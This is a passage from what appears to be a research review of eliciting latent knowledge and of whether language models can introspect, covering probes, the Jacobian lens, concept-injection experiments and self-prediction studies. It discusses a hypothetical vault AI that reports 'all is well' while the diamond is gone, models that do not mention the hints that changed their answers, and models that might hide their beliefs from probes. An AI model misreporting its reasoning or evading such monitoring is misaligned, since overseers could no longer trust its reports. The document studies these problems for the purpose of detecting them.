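Some of what a model uses never passes through the J-space. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

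They found something similar with line length. Claude can continue a text and break each line at about the right column, so it must keep track of the length. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the J-space didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear and Claude answered 46. Changing those numbers in the J-space changed its answer to 65.

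A sincere report may therefore leave out something the model is using. The vault's AI might use the tampering to predict the video, the way Claude uses the length of a line, yet be unable to report it when the owner asks whether all is well. The owner would then lose the diamond even though the AI wasn't hiding anything.

An owner who asks specifically about the camera might learn what a general question missed, just as Claude could report the length of a line once someone asked for it. These experiments don't show that there is knowledge no question can bring out. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 is a better candidate for such knowledge, because when someone asked how it got the answer, it described a method it hadn't used.

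ELK concerns what the network believes, and a network that uses the tampering to predict the video presumably considers tampering likely. By that standard, the report "all is well" is dishonest even if it is sincere. A test that used the Jacobian lens as its standard would in effect count only what the AI can report, so this AI would pass because it can't report the tampering.

### How would anyone check the reading?

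A researcher who wants to validate a reading needs a model whose beliefs they already know. *Did you lie?* points out that this requirement is circular, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. So researchers can only build test models whose lies some method can already detect.

This affected the paper's own results. To make sure the 13 models held their hidden beliefs, the researchers kept only training examples in which the belief was clear from the written reasoning. A language model that judged honesty by reading that reasoning then scored 0.82, better than any of the probes. The researchers say this is partly because they had selected beliefs that were visible there. A reading of activations can be checked against beliefs that also show up somewhere else, but ELK needs it to be reliable for beliefs that don't as well.

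How much this matters depends on the use. *Did you lie?* considers a weak hope plausible, namely that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditors. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence, which the paper considers well out of reach.

Using a reading to score reports is closer to the strong hope, because any mistake in the reading makes the score wrong too. Suppose a probe reads a model's beliefs correctly 90% of the time. A perfectly honest model would then appear to lie in 10% of its yes-or-no answers. If the probe had instead learned what a viewer would conclude, a human simulator would get a perfect score, because its answers and the reading would both copy the viewer's opinion.

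### Changing what the model represents

Researchers can partly avoid this circularity by changing the activation and watching what the model does, as in the Othello experiment. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the activations, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. These results are evidence against the worry that the lens reads something like a scoreboard, Anthropic's comparison for a signal that tracks what the model is doing without affecting it.

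The test used 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. The change made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent. These results are hard to explain if the words in the lens only reflect decisions made elsewhere.

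The same idea suggests a test for the vault. Suppose the fake screen is up and the AI can also predict the reading of a scale under the pedestal and the reaction of a guard watching the video. A researcher finds an activation pattern that seems to mean "in the room" and changes it to "gone". What should change depends on what the pattern really represents:

| What the pattern represents | Predicted weight on the scale | Predicted reaction of the guard |
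|---|---|---|
| Where the diamond is | Changes | Stays the same |
| What a viewer concludes | Stays the same | Changes |
| What the AI is about to answer | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The researcher only needs to know how the diamond's location would affect other things, not where the diamond is. This gives evidence about the human simulator that comparing answers can't.

A causal test should check a model's predictions as well as its answers. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed what Claude said about the passage and what it could work out from the language, so the pattern passes a causal test based on those answers. But Claude kept writing in Spanish. If the vault's AI works similarly, an edit might change everything it says about the diamond while its predictions still rely on another representation.

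A probe's accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the model uses what the probe reads. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, two simple kinds of probe generalized almost equally well from easy to hard questions, recovering 68% and 69% of the gap. But changing the activations along the second probe's direction affected the model's output far more than changing them along the first's.

Some causal tests bring back the original problem because they require someone to know the correct answer already. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a feature by how much strengthening it raises the probability of the correct answer, which could help only on questions with known answers.

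The test with the scale and the guard avoids this, but it needs someone who understands the situation well enough to say what should change. People know that a missing diamond makes a pedestal lighter. But if a theft exploited a property of transistors that no human knows about, nobody could say which of the AI's other predictions should change with it.

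## What must a self-report show to count as introspection, and do models' accounts of their own behaviour show it?

If people can't interpret everything in a model's activations, perhaps the model can describe them itself. An owner who knows nothing about transistors could still ask the vault's AI what made it predict that video. The AI might answer correctly by using what it learned from its training text, by guessing from its own earlier output, or by drawing on the activations it describes. Only an answer drawn from the activations gives the owner a new way to see inside the network.

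People often explain themselves wrongly without noticing. In a study the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the pair's position. Language models learn from text full of human explanations, so they can explain their own behaviour convincingly whether or not they have any access to its real causes.

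At a minimum, introspection means producing a self-report by drawing on the internal state it describes. Researchers disagree about what else it requires, and their criteria lead to different conclusions about whether a model is introspecting when it guesses its own sampling temperature.

### A model guesses its own temperature

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software that runs the model then picks a token at random, and the temperature T controls how strongly it favours high scores. A token with score z has the probability

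e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and one scores 2 points more than the other. The software picks the lower-scoring one about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 12% at 1 and 27% at 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce stranger text. The network never receives the temperature as an input, because the software applies it after the network has computed the scores. The temperature can affect the network only through the tokens already chosen.

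Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tested Google's Gemini models for introspection. When they asked for the sampling temperature, the model usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

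They count this as a minimal case of introspection. Under their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led to the answer. They reject another example, in which Gemini explained how it had composed a poem and claimed to have read it aloud several times. The model can't read aloud, so it was probably imitating how human writers describe their work.

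In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person then correctly reports whether they have a fever. Their body temperature caused the report, but they only read a thermometer, as anyone else in the room could have done.

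Their own criterion is that introspection must be more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to an outsider without special knowledge of the situation. They tested this on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. They prompted each model for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real temperature was, the models nearly always reported it as "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one.

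They then asked each model to judge sentences written by the others. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than guessing at either. This follows almost directly from the earlier result, since the researchers had used the misleading prompts at both low and high temperatures. None of the models could tell the temperature from these sentences, including the model that had written them, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider can read the temperature from the text.

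A model might in principle have an advantage here. It computed the probability of each token before the software picked one, so it could detect that the software kept picking unlikely ones. Nothing in the results suggests that these models did so.

### Stricter criteria

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state:

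- Accuracy: the description must be true.
- Grounding: it must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
- Internality: the causal path must not run through the model's own output. A model that reads its strange replies and concludes that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules does not meet this condition.
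- Metacognitive representation: the model must represent the fact about its own state before or while it reports it.

Lindsey explains the last condition with an example. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that make it say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as it naturally would, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The report is accurate and grounded, but until that last word the model had no representation of itself as thinking about love. Lindsey doesn't claim to have found such representations directly. He looks for indirect evidence of them by injecting concepts into a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices.

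Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model represents its own states as such. Merely using those states is not enough, because a language model uses its activations for everything it does, including tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as classifying a film review as positive.

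Introspection can be compared to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Accurate reports can't show which kind of process a model is running. For example, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large. That rule might detect tampering reliably without monitoring anything as its own state.

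For the elephant sentences, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Does a correct report about temperature pass? |
|---|---|
| Causal link | Yes |
| Advantage over an equally cheap outsider | No, other models do as well |
| Lindsey's four conditions | No, the causal path runs through the model's output |
| Privileged access and second-order computation | No, the model judges from text that anyone can read |

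Singh and colleagues describe evidence that would support second-order computation, though they offer no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The rest of the network should use it as information about its own processing, for example by becoming more cautious. The representation should also track the abnormality itself when the usual cue is misleading. To create a misleading cue for the simple rule above, a researcher could make the activations large without tampering, or tamper without making them large.

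### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is a self-report that is easy to score. The model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where it states a confidence of 70%. Comșa and Shanahan report that Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models in 2022, with some success, to predict whether they knew the answer to a question without referring to any particular answer. In its survey of later work, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) reports that calibration often depends on the prompt or on extra training.

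Good calibration doesn't by itself show privileged access. Suppose a model correctly answers 45 of 50 questions about capital cities and 10 of 50 about medieval bishops. An outsider who gives the model a 90% chance of being right on every capital question and 20% on every bishop question is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the model's activations. A better test is whether the model is more confident on the 10 bishop questions it gets right than on the 40 it gets wrong, and whether another model could separate them equally well.

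Singh and colleagues cite evidence that people who seem to inspect their own memory may be judging by how familiar the material feels. A model's stated confidence that it can answer a question could similarly be based on how famous the name in the question is. That confidence would still be useful to someone who doesn't know which names are famous.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does by comparing its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. The predictions concerned properties of short answers. For example, when asked to continue the phrase "Early in 1931, the", a model wrote "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, they asked it what the second character of its output would be if it received that prompt. The correct answer was "i". The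 model had to reply without first writing out any reasoning.

Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new kinds of prompts, though with the same kinds of questions about the output. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

In the main comparison, Llama 3.1 70B was trained to predict its own behaviour, and GPT-4o was trained on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. In a further experiment, a model's behaviour was changed by training it on another model's answers, with no questions about itself. Its predictions about itself then followed its new behaviour.

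Binder and colleagues say a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model given the same training data and question does not. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that a model might pass this test in ways quite unlike what we usually call introspection. Binder and colleagues themselves raise one possibility, self-simulation. The model may internally compute the answer it would give and then read off the property it was asked about, such as the answer's second character. In Singh and colleagues' terms, this gives the model privileged access but doesn't require second-order computation.

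The comparison also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. GPT-4o had to predict Llama's answer without running Llama. An outsider with access to Llama could send it the original prompt and read the second character of its answer, which would take about as much computation as asking Llama to predict that character. If that outsider counts, the 17-point advantage does not satisfy the equal-cost criterion. Self-prediction would be more valuable for situations that researchers can't stage, but the trained models struggled with tasks that needed reasoning over long outputs, such as writing a story.

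### A model and its near twin

A model might also predict itself best because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Similarly, a person may predict the accent of someone from the same town better than a stranger could, without any access to that person's thoughts. To separate this explanation from introspection, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared nearly identical models. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

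They used pairs of English sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. The model's direct preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ was

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to a sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly its reply favoured S₁. For the main analysis they kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

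If a model can introspect on its preferences, its replies should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model. The models tested showed no such advantage. How well one model's replies matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were. Both the replies and the probabilities usually favoured the grammatical sentence, so the models had understood the question. But the two often disagreed on particular pairs of sentences, with an agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

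The question "Which sentence is better English?" is about English, though, not the model's probabilities. A model could honestly pick the sentence it takes to be correct even if it tends to write something else. The researchers chose the task because linguists treat people's judgments of sentences as evidence of what those people implicitly know. Their result is a strong reason not to treat language models' judgments that way, but weaker evidence that a model couldn't report its preferences if asked.

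### Planted decision weights

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues asked models about the causes of their decisions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth was always buying a flat, for example, and Thor a refrigerator. Each character cared about five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the larger total

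w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where each a is the value of an attribute on a common scale and each w is its weight. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80, floor area −40, and everything else 0. A flat that scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area gets 72 − 20 = 52. One that scores 0.5 and 0.1 gets 40 − 4 = 36, so he takes the taller flat.

The training data contained 5,000 choices but no weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated from these the weights they actually used. In separate conversations, they showed the models two options and asked how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without letting them state a choice, so the models couldn't look back at their own decisions. The models also couldn't rely on common sense, because the weights were random and Macbeth, for example, was as likely to hate high ceilings as to love them.

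| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights reported after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.5 means the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the real weights. That is well above the original models' correlation, but the reports are still too inaccurate to rely on for any single decision. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. According to Singh and colleagues, this training also improved reports about preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

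The accurate reports still don't show that a model observes itself deciding. Training it to make choices as Macbeth may also have taught it a fact about Macbeth, such as "he likes high ceilings", which it later recalls. A person can likewise know that they are impatient without noticing impatience at the time. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected.

### Does the report share a cause with the decision?

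Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this experiment on open models to examine their parameters and activations. They trained small add-ons to models in the Qwen3 family. Models of all sizes learned to choose as the characters would, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, also learned to report the new preferences accurately, without being trained on reports. It learned to report them much later than it learned to act on them. After 1,000 training steps, the preference weights it used in its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, but only at 0.25 with those it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

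The researchers removed the add-on layer by layer to find out where the preferences were stored. In the later version of the model, the layers that mattered were five or six layers earlier. They suspected that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough for the parts that produce words to use it. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, it reported its preferences markedly better than when they trained later layers as well.

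They also looked for signs that a report and a decision have the same cause. They took 32 pairs of models; both models in a pair were trained on the same character and chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they measured how much each part of the add-on contributed to its choices and to its reports, then compared the two lists of contributions on a scale where 1 is the same pattern and 0 is no similarity. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

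The researchers found support for this by keeping only the parts of the add-on that mattered most for one task, switching off the rest, and testing the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the add-on's effect.

The method works without anyone having to understand the report, which makes it attractive for claims that nobody can check. But it distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones, because the two groups' scores overlap. The researchers also built every accurate reporter on the later version of the model and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so other effects of longer training may explain part of the difference. A shared cause is evidence of grounding, but it doesn't show whether second-order computation is involved.

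An outsider can also discover planted weights easily. Atkinson and colleagues estimated them from 16 choices per character, each a single letter, but averaged 24 longer reports to determine what the model said. If the outsider can run the model, watching it choose seems to take no more compute than asking it, and to be at least as accurate. The reports have an advantage only over an outsider who can't collect the model's choices, as Singh and colleagues note about the original experiment.

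### Hints that change an answer

A researcher can also put a cause of the model's answer in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested option, they checked whether the model had written in its reasoning, before answering, that it used the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

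A model's admission that it used the hint is weak evidence of introspection, since any reader can see the hint in the prompt and guess its effect. The omissions matter more because they show that written reasoning can look complete while leaving out something that changed the answer. But the models may not have been hiding anything. A hint can affect an answer without the model being able to report it, much as Claude used the length of a line even though no number appeared in the Jacobian lens.

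### Predicting labels taken from activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues used a cause already present in the network instead of planting one. They ran sentences through a model and labelled each one 0 or 1 according to the model's activations. They then put labelled sentences in a prompt and asked the model to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, they took its success as evidence that it could monitor those activations.

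Singh and colleagues showed that the model could have worked out these labels from the sentences alone. Some of the labels came from a probe trained to recognise ethical violations, so "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" would tend to get a different label from the same sentence with "hated". A model that can detect the moral difference could continue the pattern without introspecting on its activations.

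To remove this cue, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still assigned labels according to the activations, but those labels no longer had an obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would have achieved by always giving the more common label. This test may be too hard, because even a model that could inspect its activations might not be able to use the examples in a prompt to find an arbitrary pattern among thousands of numbers.

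Singh and colleagues' other control avoids this problem. Ji-An and colleagues also took labels from the directions in which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes to predict these labels from the fixed list of numbers the model assigns to each token before any layer processes it. The probes matched or beat the models' own predictions, so the task doesn't require access to later activations.

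They got a similar result with a test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model has to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favour Paris or Rome. For Llama 3 70B, the original study reported an accuracy of 46% for the known answer and 54% for the contradictory one. A probe that received only the names "France" and "Rome", with no indication of a conflict, scored 50% and 55%. The researchers suggest that the probe relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

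These controls show that the tests can be passed without introspection, but they don't show that the models can't introspect. For any new test of self-report, an easy check before crediting a model with knowledge of its own states is to train a simple classifier on the input and see how well it does.

### Keeping the text fixed

Aoki and colleagues designed a test that an outsider shouldn't be able to pass by reading the conversation. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal computed from their brain activity and learn to change it without being told what it measures. Ji-An and colleagues had already tried a version with language models, but in theirs a model could get the target score by writing a sentence about kindness.

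In Aoki and colleagues' version, the model has to repeat the same sentence on every turn. After each turn it gets a score from 0 to 100 and tries to raise it, but nobody tells it that the score comes from a probe on its activations. The probe might measure how positively the model represents the sentence. A more positive reading raises the score in one condition and lowers it in another, while in a third the scores are random. A model that could find and control the relevant activations would move them in opposite directions in the first two conditions.

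They ran 50 turns with each sentence, using four open models, three subjects and five layers of each network. They measured both the probe's reading and the model's own verdict on the sentence. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction:

| Comparisons | Significant |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 24 of 40 |
| Ethics | 13 of 40 |
| True and false statements | 8 of 40 |
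| Qwen3-8B, all subjects | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, all subjects | 6 of 30 |

That is far more than chance would produce, but the effects were small, and the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one. In the middle layer, the sentiment reading rose over the conversation even when the scores were random. The scores are also in the model's context, so a run of high ones might make it treat the sentence more positively without any introspective access to its activations. This could contribute to the differences.

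Success in this test would be good evidence of privileged access, but failure proves little, because a model might be able to observe a state without being able to change it. Aoki and colleagues note that more capable models might do better. A model that could adjust its activations at will could also hide its beliefs from a probe, but these models showed little such control.

### What ELK needs from a report

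An honest report doesn't have to be introspective. A model that reads its own dull sentence about elephants and answers "LOW" is honest if it considers a low temperature more likely. But someone who can read the sentence just as well learns nothing new from the answer.

Probability makes this precise. Let H be a hidden fact, E the evidence the questioner already has, and R the report. If the report depends only on E, then

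P(H | E, R) = P(H | E)

and hearing it shouldn't change the questioner's mind. Suppose the vault's owner has watched the video and thinks there is a 10% chance of a theft. A human simulator says "in the room" whether or not the diamond is there, so the owner should still think 10%. Now suppose another reporter says "gone" after 90% of thefts that look like this and on 5% of safe nights. If it says "gone", the chance of a theft rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. If it says "in the room", the chance falls to about 1%.

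The calculation assumes that the questioner has already drawn every conclusion the evidence supports, but in practice they often haven't. The drone's operator can't interpret the laser measurements, so an honest report about the shape ahead would be useful even though a better interpreter could have worked out everything in it. For questions about the world, ELK therefore doesn't require the model to have an advantage over every outsider that uses no more computation. A second AI might know just as well that the diamond is gone, but the owner would then have to get an honest answer from that AI.

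A direct translator also doesn't need second-order computation to answer questions about the diamond. It has to use the variable for the diamond's position and put the result into words, much as a model does when it reports that a film review is positive, but it doesn't have to represent the variable as one of its own states.

Questions about the model itself are more demanding. If the owner asks what made the AI say "in the room", an explanation that any reader of the conversation could have written doesn't help to rule out a human simulator. The explanation has to be grounded in the process that produced the answer and tell the owner more than they could learn from the conversation. Song, Lederman and colleagues' comparison is useful here only if the outsider is realistic, because researchers can ask a model to choose between flats sixteen times but can't stage a theft that no human would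 know how to carry out.

Second-order computation matters most when the owner asks whether the AI is guessing. A simple signal that makes the AI say "I'm guessing" could be enough if it came on whenever the AI was guessing. But if the signal only responded to unfamiliar words, it would stay off when the AI was guessing about a theft that looked like an ordinary night. A test for the vault should therefore include familiar-looking scenes where the AI has to guess and strange-looking ones where it doesn't.

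## Do models notice and report changes made inside them?

Most tests of self-report are hard to score because the researcher has no separate record of the model's internal state. For example, scoring a model's report that it is guessing requires knowing independently whether it is. Concept injection avoids this problem because the researcher creates the state. The researcher adds the activation pattern of a known concept, such as bread, to a running model and asks the model whether it notices anything, so they know what the correct report is. The text of the conversation is the same with or without the injection, so nobody can infer the answer from it.

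A human simulator should fail this test. When asked whether someone had altered its activations, it would look for signs in the conversation, find none and answer no. That answer would be correct only when no one had altered them.

### Lindsey's procedure

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, using 50 randomly chosen words. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Derive the pattern.** Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record the activations just before it replies. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. What remains is a list of numbers, v, that stands for bread.
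2. **Explain the experiment.** Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
3. **Inject.** At one layer, replace each activation h with h + αv, where α is the strength. Start just before the question and continue throughout the reply.
4. **Ask.** Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. **Judge.** Have another language model read the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept.

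The last requirement keeps the model from inferring the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The released models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. Success peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, at injection strengths of 2 and 4. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

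Models usually did not report weaker injections. Very strong ones dominated the reply, so that a model injected with "vegetables" said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At strengths in between, a model sometimes denied the injection while mentioning the injected concept. One injected with "ocean" replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Even a successful reply is only partly verified, because the models often added details the experiment can't check, such as that the thought felt intrusive or unnaturally vivid. Success also depended heavily on the explanation in step 2. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

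### Words the model didn't choose

In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether models that hadn't been told about injections consult their earlier activations. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident.

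The model could have judged "bread" unintended by rereading the conversation and noticing that the word didn't fit. To test this, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intended much more often, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. The visible text was the same throughout, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its activations before the word appeared.

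This is good evidence of grounding, but the model's report is false because Lindsey chose the word. A model that consults its own activations can still be wrong about its past if someone has altered them. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network, where injections did little in the main experiment. The two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, so success at one is weak evidence of a general ability to introspect.

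### Does an injection just make the model say yes?

A model normally answers no when asked whether it detects an injection. If an injection made the model more likely to say yes to any question, the model would seem to detect injections without having any information about them.

To check whether injections make a model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same patterns before unrelated questions whose answer was no. Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often. The evidence from open models is more mixed. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, describe an experiment by Victor Godet on Mistral-22B, in which an injection pushed the model towards "yes" about as much on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on the detection question. *Introspection or entropy?* raises the same objection after testing open models on unrelated factual questions.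 It adds that once a model has said yes, the prompt itself leads it to name a concept.

Simple factual questions may be too easy to serve as controls, because a model can be certain that 1 + 1 isn't 3. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions much closer to the original. They told Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about injections as before, but then asked whether another model had received one, whether it felt as though it had hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

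At many layers, an injection made Qwen report a thought in the other model as often as in itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are not evidence that it noticed the injection. At other layers, it reported its own injection more often than anything else, but it still made false reports frequently. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials and agreed about the cow in 16%. A detection rate therefore means little until researchers have compared it with how often the model says yes to a similar question whose answer is no.

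### Asking where instead of whether

A better reply to the objection is to ask a question that a model can't get right just by favouring "yes". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled words. They either injected a concept at one of the words or injected nothing, and the model had to give the label of the word where the injection happened, or answer "none" if there wasn't one. They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so they needed no judge and the model couldn't use its own reply as a clue.

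The results are averages over six kinds of labels, such as digits in order and letters in random order:

| Model | Named the right word after an injection | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. A general shift towards "yes" might explain why a model named some word, but not why it named the right one so often. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) had already tested Llama 3.1 8B on both kinds of question. According to Zou and colleagues, it found that the model's success on yes-or-no questions came partly from a general shift towards "yes", but that the model still showed some ability on a harder version with ten sentences.

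These figures probably overstate how well the models would do on an ordinary concept. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept the 300 concepts the model located most accurately in a preliminary test. The format also mattered a lot. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

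Size alone doesn't explain the successes either, because random patterns of the same size don't work as well as concepts. In Zou and colleagues' task, the models' accuracy was below 10% with random patterns. In Lindsey's task, Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns only when they were about four times as strong as the usual injection, and then it noticed 9 in 100.

Macar and colleagues found further evidence against a simple bias towards "yes" inside Gemma 3 27B. They took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted one concept's pattern from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. The model reported both injections in 23.3% of pairs. This shouldn't happen if detection depends only on how far an injection moves the activations in one "yes" direction, because reversing a successful injection should then make it fail. One direction did matter, since detection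 fell from 66.1% to 39.0% when they replaced that part of a well-detected concept's pattern with the same part of a poorly detected concept's. But replacing everything except that part lowered detection to 44.4%, so the bias is at most a partial explanation.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Naming the concept is less impressive than it seems, because the injection itself can supply the right word once the model has to name a thought, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

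Lederman and Mahowald tested whether models can detect and name concepts injected into them, using 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen claimed a detection in 53.9% of its usable replies but named the right concept in 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed a detection in the 30 to 50 trials without an injection.

The wrong answers had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong guesses were generally more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If a model had partly read the pattern for "violin", we might expect it to guess a related word such as "music" or "guitar".

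Wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen claimed a detection about as often as before, but at the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that these models detect that something has changed, but not what it is. The correct guesses come mostly from the injection continuing to affect the model as it replies.

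Macar and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In Gemma, detection worked best when they injected the concept at a middle layer. When they wrote "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for the model, it named the concept more accurately as they moved the injection to later layers.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that some information about an injected concept remained after the injection stopped. They injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model to pick the concept from a randomly ordered, numbered list. A tendency to write about the concept wouldn't help the model much, because the answer was a number.

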